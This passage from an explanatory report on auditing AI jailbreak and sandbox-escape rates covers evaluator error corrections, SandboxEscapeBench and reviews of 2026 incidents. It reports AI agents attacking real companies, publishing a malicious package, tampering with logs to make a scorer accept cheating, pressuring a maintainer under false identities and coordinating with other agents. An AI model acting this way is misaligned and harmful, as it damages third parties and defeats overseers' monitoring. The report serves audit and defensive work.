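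The same caution applies to missed escapes. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents, describes a check in which researchers read equal numbers of runs that its evaluators had marked as successful and failed attacks. They agreed with the two evaluators on 94% and 98% of runs, and every mistake was a false alarm. Because "success" verdicts made up half of each sample, about 12% and 4% of them were wrong. The researchers found no missed attacks but warn that this doesn't imply an error rate of zero. If a large audit contained one missed escape in every 500 unflagged runs, a reader who checked 100 of those runs would most likely find none.

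For rare escapes, the best correction is to have people read every flagged transcript. Here they would read 209 transcripts and should confirm 9 or 10 escapes. The confirmed escapes give a minimum escape rate of about 0.1% for this set of runs, and this minimum does not depend on the evaluator's false positive rate. Dividing it by the evaluator's sensitivity then accounts for the escapes the evaluator missed. This is the precision correction with every flag checked, and it works because the sensitivity is high.

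### Error rates from another model or attack

Labeling transcripts by reading them takes a lot of work, so an auditor may want to measure an evaluator's error rates once and reuse them. This is safe only if the evaluator makes errors at the same rates on the new transcripts.

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two equally safe models for which the evaluator reports rates of 46% and 60%. The table gives the error rates implied by their example and the resulting corrected rates.

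| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 76% | 90% |
| **False positive rate** | 16% | 30% |
| **Reported rate** | 46% | 60% |
| **Corrected with the model's own error rates** | 50% | 50% |
| **Corrected with model A's error rates** | 50% | 73% |
| **Corrected with the average of both** | 38% | 62% |

If the auditor labels only model A's transcripts and uses the resulting error rates for both models, model B looks far less safe. Averaging the error rates is worse here than making no correction. The correction divides the gap between the models by J, which is 0.6, so a false gap of 14 points grows to 23.

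Chouldechova and colleagues cite several reasons to expect such differences. Another team noticed that both of its evaluators often misjudged Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but rarely made this mistake on other models. An evaluator may also favour text that its own model wrote, or err more often on long answers. Errors can depend on the attack too, since adding nonsense strings to a prompt can produce garbled answers, and one classifier flagged answers that contained only special markers, such as the end-of-text marker.

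Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in real data where an evaluator reversed the ranking of two models and correcting for its errors widened the gap. The test concerned correct answers to exam questions rather than safety, so the truth was known. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the evaluator, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen estimator with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, and the whole interval, from 19 to 49 points behind, wrongly favored Qwen.

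The evaluator's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true value.

Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but failing to find one doesn't make it safe to do so. In the mathematics results, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Correcting both models with the same error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

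The safest approach is to label a random sample of transcripts from every combination of model and attack that the auditor wants to compare. With five models, ten attacks and 200 labels per combination, that means 10,000 labels. If that is too many, the auditor can label only the combinations behind her main claims and make weaker claims about the rest. Fiedler warns against trying several corrections and keeping the one with the most favourable result.

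### Repeated attempts

False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts if one flag is enough to count a request as broken. An evaluator with a false positive rate of F clears K harmless answers with probability (1 − F)^K, if its errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − F)^K

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical false positive rate of 1%. After 50 attempts per request, 39.5% of requests would count as broken even if no answer was harmful. The table extends the calculation.

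| False positive rate per answer | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| **1%** | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| **2%** | 2.0% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 86.7% |

The formula assumes that the evaluator is equally likely to misjudge any harmless answer. False alarms probably cluster on certain requests, so they affect fewer requests than the formula predicts. If the evaluator always misjudged answers to 1% of requests and never any others, the share of requests with a false alarm would stay at 1% after any number of attempts. In the test by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the flags that GPT-5-mini gave Gemma-2-9B behind the paraphrasing defence clustered in this way. They reached 41% of requests after 100 attempts, but would have reached about 85% if spread evenly.

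An auditor therefore can't rely on the formula to correct a rate per request. She should instead measure the evaluator's errors per request, by having people read every flagged answer for a sample of requests and count the requests that contain a real escape. Alternatively, she could require two or three flags before counting a request as broken, though this will miss requests where only one attempt succeeded.

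Real escapes accumulate in the same way, so corrected rates are comparable only if they are based on the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack had 392 attempts at each request and its rival had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They also sent each unaltered request from another study to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best attack in that study had scored 88%, under a different evaluator.

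### The Coin Flip study

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applied the precision correction to five common attack methods, one of which sends the harmful request unchanged. It tested them with 100 requests from HarmBench on four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The StrongREJECT classifier scored all the answers, and people then rated 6,642 of the flagged answers from 1 to 5, with 3 (partial compliance) or more counted as harmful.

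People judged 1,437 (22%) of the flagged answers harmful, so nearly four in five of the labelled flags were false alarms. The paper prints 78% next to the 1,437, but its counts and its description of the scores fit 22%.

The researchers then tested four other evaluators, all trained for safety work, on 2,746 of the labelled answers. For each model and attack, half the answers were harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The evaluators' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures).

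Accuracy also depended on which model had written the answer. On answers to unchanged requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. It was right 90% of the time in Gao's test, which used its developers' own validation set. Another evaluator, JailJudge, was given pairs of one harmful and one harmless answer from Llama. It scored the harmful one higher between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have made it reliable.

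In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest escape rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected each rate by multiplying it by precision, and the lowest afterward. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the answer that an evaluator rates most harmful. With so many attempts, false alarms may account for a large part of its original lead.

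The near-chance accuracy figures describe difficult cases, and an evaluator's accuracy across an ordinary audit can be much higher. People labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that evaluators find easy. If 90% of an audit's transcripts are plain refusals that an evaluator always gets right, and it is right on 55% of the others, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. The difficult cases still matter a great deal because they largely determine the escape rate.

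Best-of-N's new ranking in last place is also uncertain. Nobody labelled the unflagged answers, so StrongREJECT's sensitivity is unknown, and it may have missed more escapes under some attacks than under others. The correction also treats each broken request as if it had only one flagged answer. If 22% of flags are right and the mistakes are independent, a request with five flagged answers has a 71% chance of containing a real escape. The researchers show that this chance rises with the number of flags, and recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

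The study covers no commercial models or added defences. None of its four evaluators was a general-purpose model following written instructions, which many audits now use. Such an evaluator might do much better on the same answers, or fail on different ones. Finding the attacks' true ranking would also require labelling a random sample of the unflagged answers from each attack.

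## Reviewing agent runs for sandbox escapes

Unlike a chatbot that gives away the ending of a novel, an agent that escapes its sandbox leaves evidence outside the transcript. The other computers it acts on keep their own records, which an auditor can use to check an evaluator's verdict. But agent runs can be so long and numerous that no person or program examines the one in which the escape happened.

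### Evidence that an agent got out

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted file** | The agent obtained text stored only outside the sandbox | Escapes that never touch the file, the route taken, the agent's reasons |
| **Network logs** | A machine in the test contacted an outside address | Whether the contact was allowed, and escapes that cause no outside traffic |
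| **Model reading transcripts** | What the agent did and wrote, across millions of runs | Events missing from the transcript, and false claims by the agent that the model accepts |
| **Person reading transcripts** | Whether a disputed action crossed the boundary | Most runs in a large audit, for lack of time |

Planting a file outside the sandbox is the clearest way to tell whether an agent escaped. SandboxEscapeBench, introduced in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, runs the agent in a container (an isolated space for programs) inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer). The file is in the virtual machine but outside the container, and a text-matching rule checks whether the agent retrieved the exact string in it. The agent is very unlikely to guess the string, so the rule should almost never raise a false alarm. The virtual machine also keeps an agent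 that escapes the container away from the real host. The researchers confirmed that a reference solution retrieves the file in each of the 18 tasks, so a failed run doesn't mean that the task was impossible.

A matching string doesn't show how the agent got it. During development, models escaped by four routes that the researchers hadn't planned. The researchers closed these routes and look for new ones by reading the transcripts of successful runs. This check misses any agent that leaves the container by an unplanned route but never reads the file, because the rule counts its run as a failure.

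Shortcuts are common in other cyber tests too. The Decoder reports that all five models in one set of UK AISI tests tried to get around the rules. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

SandboxEscapeBench also can't show whether a model would escape a sandbox without being asked, because the prompt makes escape the objective. A low score may mean only that the agent ran out of time. The researchers gave the original models 2.5 million tokens per run and later models 100 million, so a reader can't attribute the whole difference in scores between the two groups to the models.

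In the case described in UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first evidence came from network logs. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a cyber test. The agents were allowed to use the internet, so the traffic alone didn't prove that anything was wrong. Staff had to review an agent's activity to discover that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project.

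Logs are good evidence only if the agent can't change them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Greenblatt writes in a summary that the agents tried to tamper with logs while working out how to make the test's scorer accept cheating. Auditors should therefore store logs on a machine that the agent can't reach.

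### Whether it counts as an escape

Even when nobody disputes what an agent did, people may disagree about whether to call it an escape.

| Case | Outside access intended? | Barrier broken? |
|---|---|---|
| **Success on SandboxEscapeBench** | Yes, it was the task | Yes |
| **OpenAI agents and Hugging Face** | No | Yes, through an unknown software flaw |
| **Anthropic's incidents** | No | No, internet access was open by mistake |
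| **UK AISI's incident** | Internet access was, but not the agents' use of it | No |

If an escape means breaking through a barrier, only the SandboxEscapeBench and Hugging Face cases count. If it means acting on systems outside the task's intended scope, the SandboxEscapeBench case does not count, but the other three do. UK AISI says its own case was not a sandbox escape, but treated it as a serious security incident. An auditor who reports only "escapes" should say which definition she used and separately list any harmful actions that fall outside it.

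### The first Anthropic search

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber evaluations two days later and had found three incidents by 24 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access.

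All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a secret string. Anthropic had told the agents they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. In a fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the sixth, an internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's system.

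The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August, while gathering material for METR to review. They contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a third party's systems in January. The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April.

This was a failure of coverage. Anthropic had given the search to an AI agent because there were many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly. The search never reached the January run, so no evaluator had cleared it. A wrong verdict is a different failure, in which an evaluator reads a transcript and misjudges it. Better instructions or a stronger model can reduce wrong verdicts, but they can't help with a transcript that nobody submits for review. Checking the evaluator against reference labels wouldn't reveal a coverage failure either,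 because an evaluator could be right on every transcript it reads and still miss the January incident.

Deliberately reviewing only a sample of runs creates the same risk. Sampling can give a good estimate of a common behaviour, but it is a poor way to find a single serious event. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If a company randomly reviews 10% of its runs, it has a 10% chance of including an incident confined to one run. For an incident spread over four runs, like the one with Opus 4.7, the chance of including at least one of them is 34%.

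A coverage failure can also delay disclosure, because a duty to report serious incidents begins only when a company knows about them (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, 2026).

### The two-stage scan

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. The wider search included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and logs from subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work.

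A filter first searched the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged, 1.9% of the total. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out milder ones.

Dividing the number of incidents by 481 million would not give a meaningful escape rate. One run can produce several subagent logs, and many of the transcripts may come from runs where the agent had no opportunity to reach a real outside system.

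Scanning in two stages saves a great deal of work, but an incident has to pass every step to be found:

Share of incidents found = coverage × filter's sensitivity × reviewer's sensitivity

The reviewer's sensitivity here is the share of incidents it recognises among those the filter passes on. Suppose 100 runs contain serious escapes. If the collection includes 95 of them, the filter passes on 90% of those, and the reviewer recognises 80% of the ones it receives, the scan finds about 68. A perfect reviewer would raise the total only to about 86, because it would never receive the other 14 or 15. If people then check the reviewer's flags, the checkers' sensitivity becomes a fourth factor.

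Human reviewers can also discard real cases. In its separate monitoring of training environments, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

A filter that looks for signs of internet access is suited to incidents like the four Anthropic knew about. It could miss an agent that moved from its container to the host machine without contacting the internet, the kind of escape SandboxEscapeBench tests. It could also miss a run if the software cut the relevant tool output from the transcript, or if the outside system appeared only under a name that looked internal.

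Anthropic separately used automated monitors to look for sandbox escapes and misconfigurations in recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, the monitors found no agent breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none had compromised an outside system.

### Testing the scan

Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the scan would find unknown ones. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they are not a random sample, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the wider scan.

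Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the filter rejected would help little, because serious escapes are rare. If the rejected transcripts contained ten serious escapes, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.02% chance of including at least one.

An auditor could instead plant test cases. She would copy the transcripts of known incidents, change the names, addresses, tools and wording, and add them to the collection before the scan starts. If the filter sends 45 of 50 copies to the reviewer, who flags 36, then the filter missed 5 and the reviewer missed 9. She should also include a few escapes of other kinds, such as one that never leaves the host machine. The test can't measure how well the scan finds kinds of escape that nobody has thought of.

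To check that the collection includes every run, the auditor needs a list of runs from a different source, such as the scheduler that started them or the bills for model use. Any listed run without a transcript in the collection is a gap. Planted transcripts can't reveal these gaps, because the auditor puts them in the collection herself. Outside partners should supply their own lists, since the developer may not know about every run or every route to the internet.

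### Monitors that disagreed

Anthropic later tested several existing monitors (evaluators that flag or block dangerous actions) on the first three incidents. Some would have caught all three, while others would have done poorly on one, though which one varied by monitor.

Part of the disagreement came from differences in purpose. The monitors that caught every incident included classifiers meant to stop people from using Claude for hacking. These classifiers flagged the exercise itself, before the agents had reached the internet. They would have stopped the runs, but their flags aren't evidence that they can distinguish an escape from an ordinary hacking exercise.

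The agent's written reasoning also affected the verdicts. One monitor would probably have missed an incident because the agent kept describing its surroundings as simulated. In another incident, the same monitor relied on the agent's reasoning to recognise the harm. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would therefore make incidents like the first easier to detect and incidents like the second harder. An auditor can run the evaluator with and without the reasoning and have a person read the transcripts on which the verdicts differ.

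Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Later audits will have to count blocked attempts separately, because a run that ends at the attempt can't contain a completed escape. Otherwise, a fall in escapes caused entirely by the blocking could look like better behaviour by the model.

### The revised explanation

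Anthropic never withdrew its finding that the agents had entered real systems. It did change its explanation of why they had done so.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the agents that they had no internet access, and they appeared to treat the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. It wrote that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

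The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. In the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real at only 1% of its actions. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model didn't address it at 27% of its actions. But the original model described the outputs as part of a simulation at the other 72%, so the actions where it didn't address the question explain only part of the gap.

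Anthropic also replayed the run from selected points after editing the evidence. In replays from just before the model committed to publishing the package, signs that the system was real made the model acknowledge this possibility more often, up from about 11% of replays to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%. When the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

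Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's system fell from 69% to 23%, and in most of those it only read from the system. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.

The research model's case shows that one run can establish little about a model's usual behaviour. In July, Anthropic presented the model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if its decisions depend heavily on earlier ones, it might never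 stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

Prompted models classified most of the outputs in these experiments, and Anthropic could not check all of their verdicts by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates. That is reasonable if the evaluator makes the same errors in each condition. But an edit that adds evidence of a real system also changes the text the evaluator reads, which could change its errors, so people should check some verdicts from each condition.

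An auditor should keep these explanations out of the escape verdict. Whatever the agents believed, the software registry could confirm that it had received the package, and affected companies could check their own records for traces of access. Anthropic corrected factual points of this kind in its September report, such as the statement that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems, when it had got into one. The model's reasons are harder to check, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

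### How UK AISI counted 19 actions

UK AISI was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks. After the network alert, it reviewed all 122 runs with automated transcript scans and expert readers. It found 19 distinct actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The table gives the counts for each model. The percentages and the split of the 10 runs between the models are calculated from UK AISI's figures.

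| Tested model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| **The other five models** | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

Ten of 122 is a rate per run, but the count of 19 actions has no natural denominator because an agent can take any number of actions in a run. UK AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Most belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into the open-source project, which included using false identities to pressure a maintainer. A reviewer who split that effort into smaller steps would have reported a higher total for the same behaviour.

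The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used this material. Some of their actions might not have happened if the earlier run had gone differently, so an ordinary confidence interval around 8% or 21% would be too narrow.

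Whether an action counts as "unsanctioned" also depends on whose standard the reviewer applies. OpenAI explains that UK AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated networks, and that the prompt named several systems as out of scope. But nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access, and some prompts led them to believe, wrongly, that the task couldn't be solved within its limits. These facts may help explain the agents' actions, but the actions were still outside what UK AISI had intended to allow.

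Clearer prompts would make runs easier to judge later. Anthropic now asks its outside partners to state the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase limits as instructions. If someone leaves the internet connection open by mistake, an agent told "You should not access the internet" still has a clear rule. If the prompt instead said "You do not have internet access", that statement would be false, and the evaluator would have to decide what the agent should have concluded from it.

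### Rates from simulated attacks

Simulations let auditors repeat a dangerous situation many times without affecting real systems. Anthropic built a capture-the-flag exercise that an agent could complete only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic advises caution about these rates. An automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, which probably made it more common than it would have been in a fixed environment. When the newer models acted harmfully, they always correctly described the environment as simulated, so it is uncertain how often they would act harmfully on a real network.

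In a second set of simulations, the agents could complete ordinary programming and data tasks only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to try, but its chart shows attempts in 59% of runs for Mythos 5 and 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 made an attempt in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

UK AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others will install. The attack rate in any such test depends on how far an attack has to get before the evaluator counts it. If an agent writes malicious code in 40 of 100 runs, uploads it in 15 and gets another system to install it in 5, its attack rate could be 40%, 15% or 5%.

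### METR's investigation

Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. UK AISI also plans to have METR review its incident.

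The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had much less time than this. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They state in their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A statement like this helps readers judge whether the company could have influenced the result by withholding information.

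Access to transcripts outside the incident period is especially useful because it lets METR look for gaps in Anthropic's search as well as recheck its verdicts. With only the seven runs that Anthropic identified, METR could dispute the explanation of each one but couldn't find any that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so other researchers can apply their own evaluators to it.

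## Reporting an escape result and judging one

The published transcript of the Mythos 5 run is good evidence that the model uploaded a malicious package to a public registry. It can't show how often the model would do this, whether other models are worse, or whether Anthropic has found every such run. The evaluator needs different evidence for each of these claims.

### Four claims

To claim that an escape happened, an auditor needs one transcript that a person has checked against the success criterion. The evaluator only has to find that transcript. If nine flags in ten are false alarms, the auditor wastes time reading them, but the tenth transcript still shows the chatbot naming the gardener. An agent may misreport its actions, so when testing one, the auditor also needs outside evidence, such as the string from a planted file.

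Anyone reporting an escape rate needs to know the evaluator's sensitivity and false positive rate on transcripts like those in the audit. They also have to say how they chose the prompts and how many attempts they made at each, because a chatbot might give away the ending in 14% of attempts by a determined attacker but almost never to an ordinary reader.

An evaluator can rank two models correctly even if it gets both escape rates wrong. Suppose it catches 70% of escapes and wrongly flags 10% of non-escapes for both models. If the true escape rates are 20% and 10%, the reported rates are 22% and 16%, which preserves the order. But if the evaluator wrongly flags 20% of the second model's non-escapes, that model's reported rate rises to 25% and the order reverses. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the evaluator's error rates are similar for both models, or a separate correction for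 each.

Comparing reports is harder still. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, that organisations use different evaluators, attempt limits and reporting conventions. They gave a high escape rate no extra weight as evidence when a study left its evaluator or number of attempts unclear.

To claim that she found no escapes, the auditor has to know what share of escapes her search would have found, which is its coverage multiplied by the evaluator's sensitivity. The rule for clean samples then gives an approximate 95% limit:

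Highest plausible escape rate ≈ 3 / (number of runs × share of escapes the search would find)

If a search of 1,000 independent runs finds no escapes, the upper limit on the escape rate depends on the share of escapes the search would catch. The limit is 0.3% if the search would catch all of them and 0.5% if it would catch 60%. With an evaluator like Qwen2.5-3B, which caught 6% of escapes in Gao's test, the limit is 5%. If nobody has measured that share, finding no escapes doesn't set a limit.

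### How one disagreement rate affects different claims

Suppose evaluators A and B each score 1,000 transcripts from four models and disagree on 4% of each model's transcripts. A's scores give escape rates of 30% for model W, 12% for X, 10% for Y and zero for Z.

| Claim based on A's verdicts | What B's verdicts could show | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|
| **W escaped at least once, in a transcript that a person confirmed** | Nothing that changes the claim | Yes |
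| **W's escape rate is about 30%** | 26% to 34% | Roughly |
| **W is worse than Y, by 20 points** | A gap of 12 to 28 points | Yes, though the size may change |
| **X is worse than Y, by 2 points** | X anywhere from 6 points better to 10 points worse | Not without further evidence |
| **Z never escaped** | 40 transcripts flagged | Not until people have read the 40 |

A disagreement rate of 4% is small compared with a gap of 20 points but large compared with a gap of 2. For Z, the disagreements can't cancel out, because A flagged nothing and so B must have flagged all 40 disputed transcripts. If people reject all 40 flags, the claim about Z becomes more credible, but if they confirm even one, the claim is false.

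These ranges cover only what would happen if B replaced A, and mistakes that the two share could put the true rates outside them.

### A model statement

The following statement comes from the invented audit of the publisher's chatbot. It summarises the detailed version record and adds the results of the later checks.

> The auditor sent the chatbot 200 prompts designed to draw out the novel's ending, three times each. The evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (`claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`) with instructions version 4 and success criterion version 2.0, counted 84 escapes in 600 attempts, a raw escape rate of 14.0%. One person settled three transcripts on which the evaluator gave no readable verdict. The full version record is attached. When rerun on the same transcripts, the evaluator changed 6 verdicts, a flip rate of 1.0%. A second evaluator, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the first on 27 transcripts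 (4.5%), clearing 16 that the first had flagged and flagging 11 that it had cleared. Two reviewers who had not seen these verdicts read all 84 transcripts flagged by the first evaluator and a random 200 of the other 516. They confirmed 66 of the 84 flags and found 2 escapes among the 200, which gives the first evaluator an estimated sensitivity of 93% and a false positive rate of 3.4%. The corrected escape rate is 11.9%, with a 95% interval of 11.3% to 14.1% for these 600 transcripts and 8.5% to 15.3% for new attempts of the same kind. The publisher keeps the transcripts private because they reveal the ending, but two outside researchers have read them under a confidentiality agreement. The verdicts on every transcript are public, without the text.

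The statement supports two of the four claims. The chatbot certainly gave the ending away, because people confirmed 68 escapes, and the corrected rate has an interval that allows for uncertainty from the human sample. The statement doesn't support a comparison with another chatbot, because nobody has measured the evaluator's errors on any other chatbot's answers.

The first interval accounts only for escapes that the evaluator may have missed among these 600 transcripts. The second also accounts for chance in the choice of prompts and in the chatbot's answers, and for the fact that three attempts at one prompt tend to have similar results. A publisher deciding whether to release the chatbot needs the second interval.

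### When an item is missing

Few reports contain all of this. The reader's response should depend on which item is missing and which claim the report makes.

| Missing item | How the reader should respond |
|---|---|
| **Evaluator version** | Accept escapes that people confirmed, but don't compare the rate with one from another date or report |
| **Flip rate** | Accept results far from any limit, and distrust a pass or fail that depends on a few transcripts |
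| **Disagreement with another evaluator** | Rely on the human labels if there are any; otherwise treat a close ranking as one evaluator's opinion |
| **Errors on reference labels** | Read the escape rate as the share of attempts that this evaluator flagged |
| **Raw rate** | Ask for it, since nobody can check the correction without it |
| **Corrected rate** | Calculate it from the raw rate and the error rates |
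| **Access to transcripts** | Look for an independent reviewer who has read them; otherwise the result depends on trust in the auditor |

If a report omits the corrected rate, that is the easiest missing figure to recover, because readers can calculate it from the others. In the model statement, the calculation is (14.0 − 3.4) / (93 − 3.4) = 11.8%, which differs from the published 11.9% only because of rounding.

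Missing error rates are the most serious omission, but a reader can still judge whether false positives alone could explain the result. If the model never escaped, the reported escape rate would equal the evaluator's false positive rate. A reported 60% would then require an evaluator that wrongly flags 60% of non-escapes, which is worse than most published evaluators. A reported 10% would require a false positive rate of only 10%, and JailbreakBench's evaluator had a rate of 12% in Mu's test. Without error rates or confirmed transcripts, a report of 10% is therefore weak evidence that the model escaped even once.

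An evaluator model's errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Failure First, a research group that also sells services, used a small Qwen3 model to judge 10,944 results before anyone compared its verdicts with a person's. The comparison covered only 20 results, but the model was right on 15% of them, and the group stopped using it.

Failure First also proposes a disclosure card that includes whether the evaluator's maker built any of the tested models, since an evaluator may favour its own maker's style. Someone still has to check the card, because the group's own example gives "false" for that question even though, according to the note beneath it, DeepSeek made both the evaluator and one of the tested models.

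### What published standards ask

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises outside testers on behalf of ten network members, including the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. All three address automated evaluators directly.

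| | McCaslin and colleagues | International Network | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity of the evaluator** | Base model and any modifications | Scoring settings and code version | Specifications, rubric and version identifiers |
| **Check against people** | Say whether anyone checked the evaluator, and report the agreement | Check it on a representative sample | State the evaluator's error rates as a source of uncertainty |
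| **Material to keep or share** | Description of the instructions, with an example prompt for full credit | Complete logs for both the tested model and the evaluator | Everything needed to rerun the test, publicly or in confidence |

The criteria from McCaslin and colleagues are the most detailed about reporting, but they leave gaps. They call for the exact version of the tested model but only the base model of the evaluator, such as "GPT-4o". A developer can also earn full credit without checking the evaluator if the report briefly explains why. If someone did check it, a single agreement figure is enough. The example answer in the standard reports a correlation of about 0.8 between the evaluator and three experts on 192 responses. Readers can't tell from a correlation whether the evaluator scored too high or too low, so they can't correct the result. For an escape audit, the two-by-two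 table of verdicts would be more useful.

The International Network recommends using the same scoring criteria and evaluators for every model in a comparison. This removes one source of false differences between models, but an evaluator may still make errors more often on some models than on others. The Network also suggests measuring agreement between several evaluators and using prediction-powered inference.

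Neither document was written for escape tests. McCaslin and colleagues say their standard isn't sufficient for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses. The International Network leaves out safeguard testing and tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. An auditor can borrow from both documents but can't claim that following them makes an escape audit complete.

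Vishwarupe and colleagues do cover such claims, for example that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts from HarmBench. In their proposed checklist, they also ask for a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty with every numerical safety claim.

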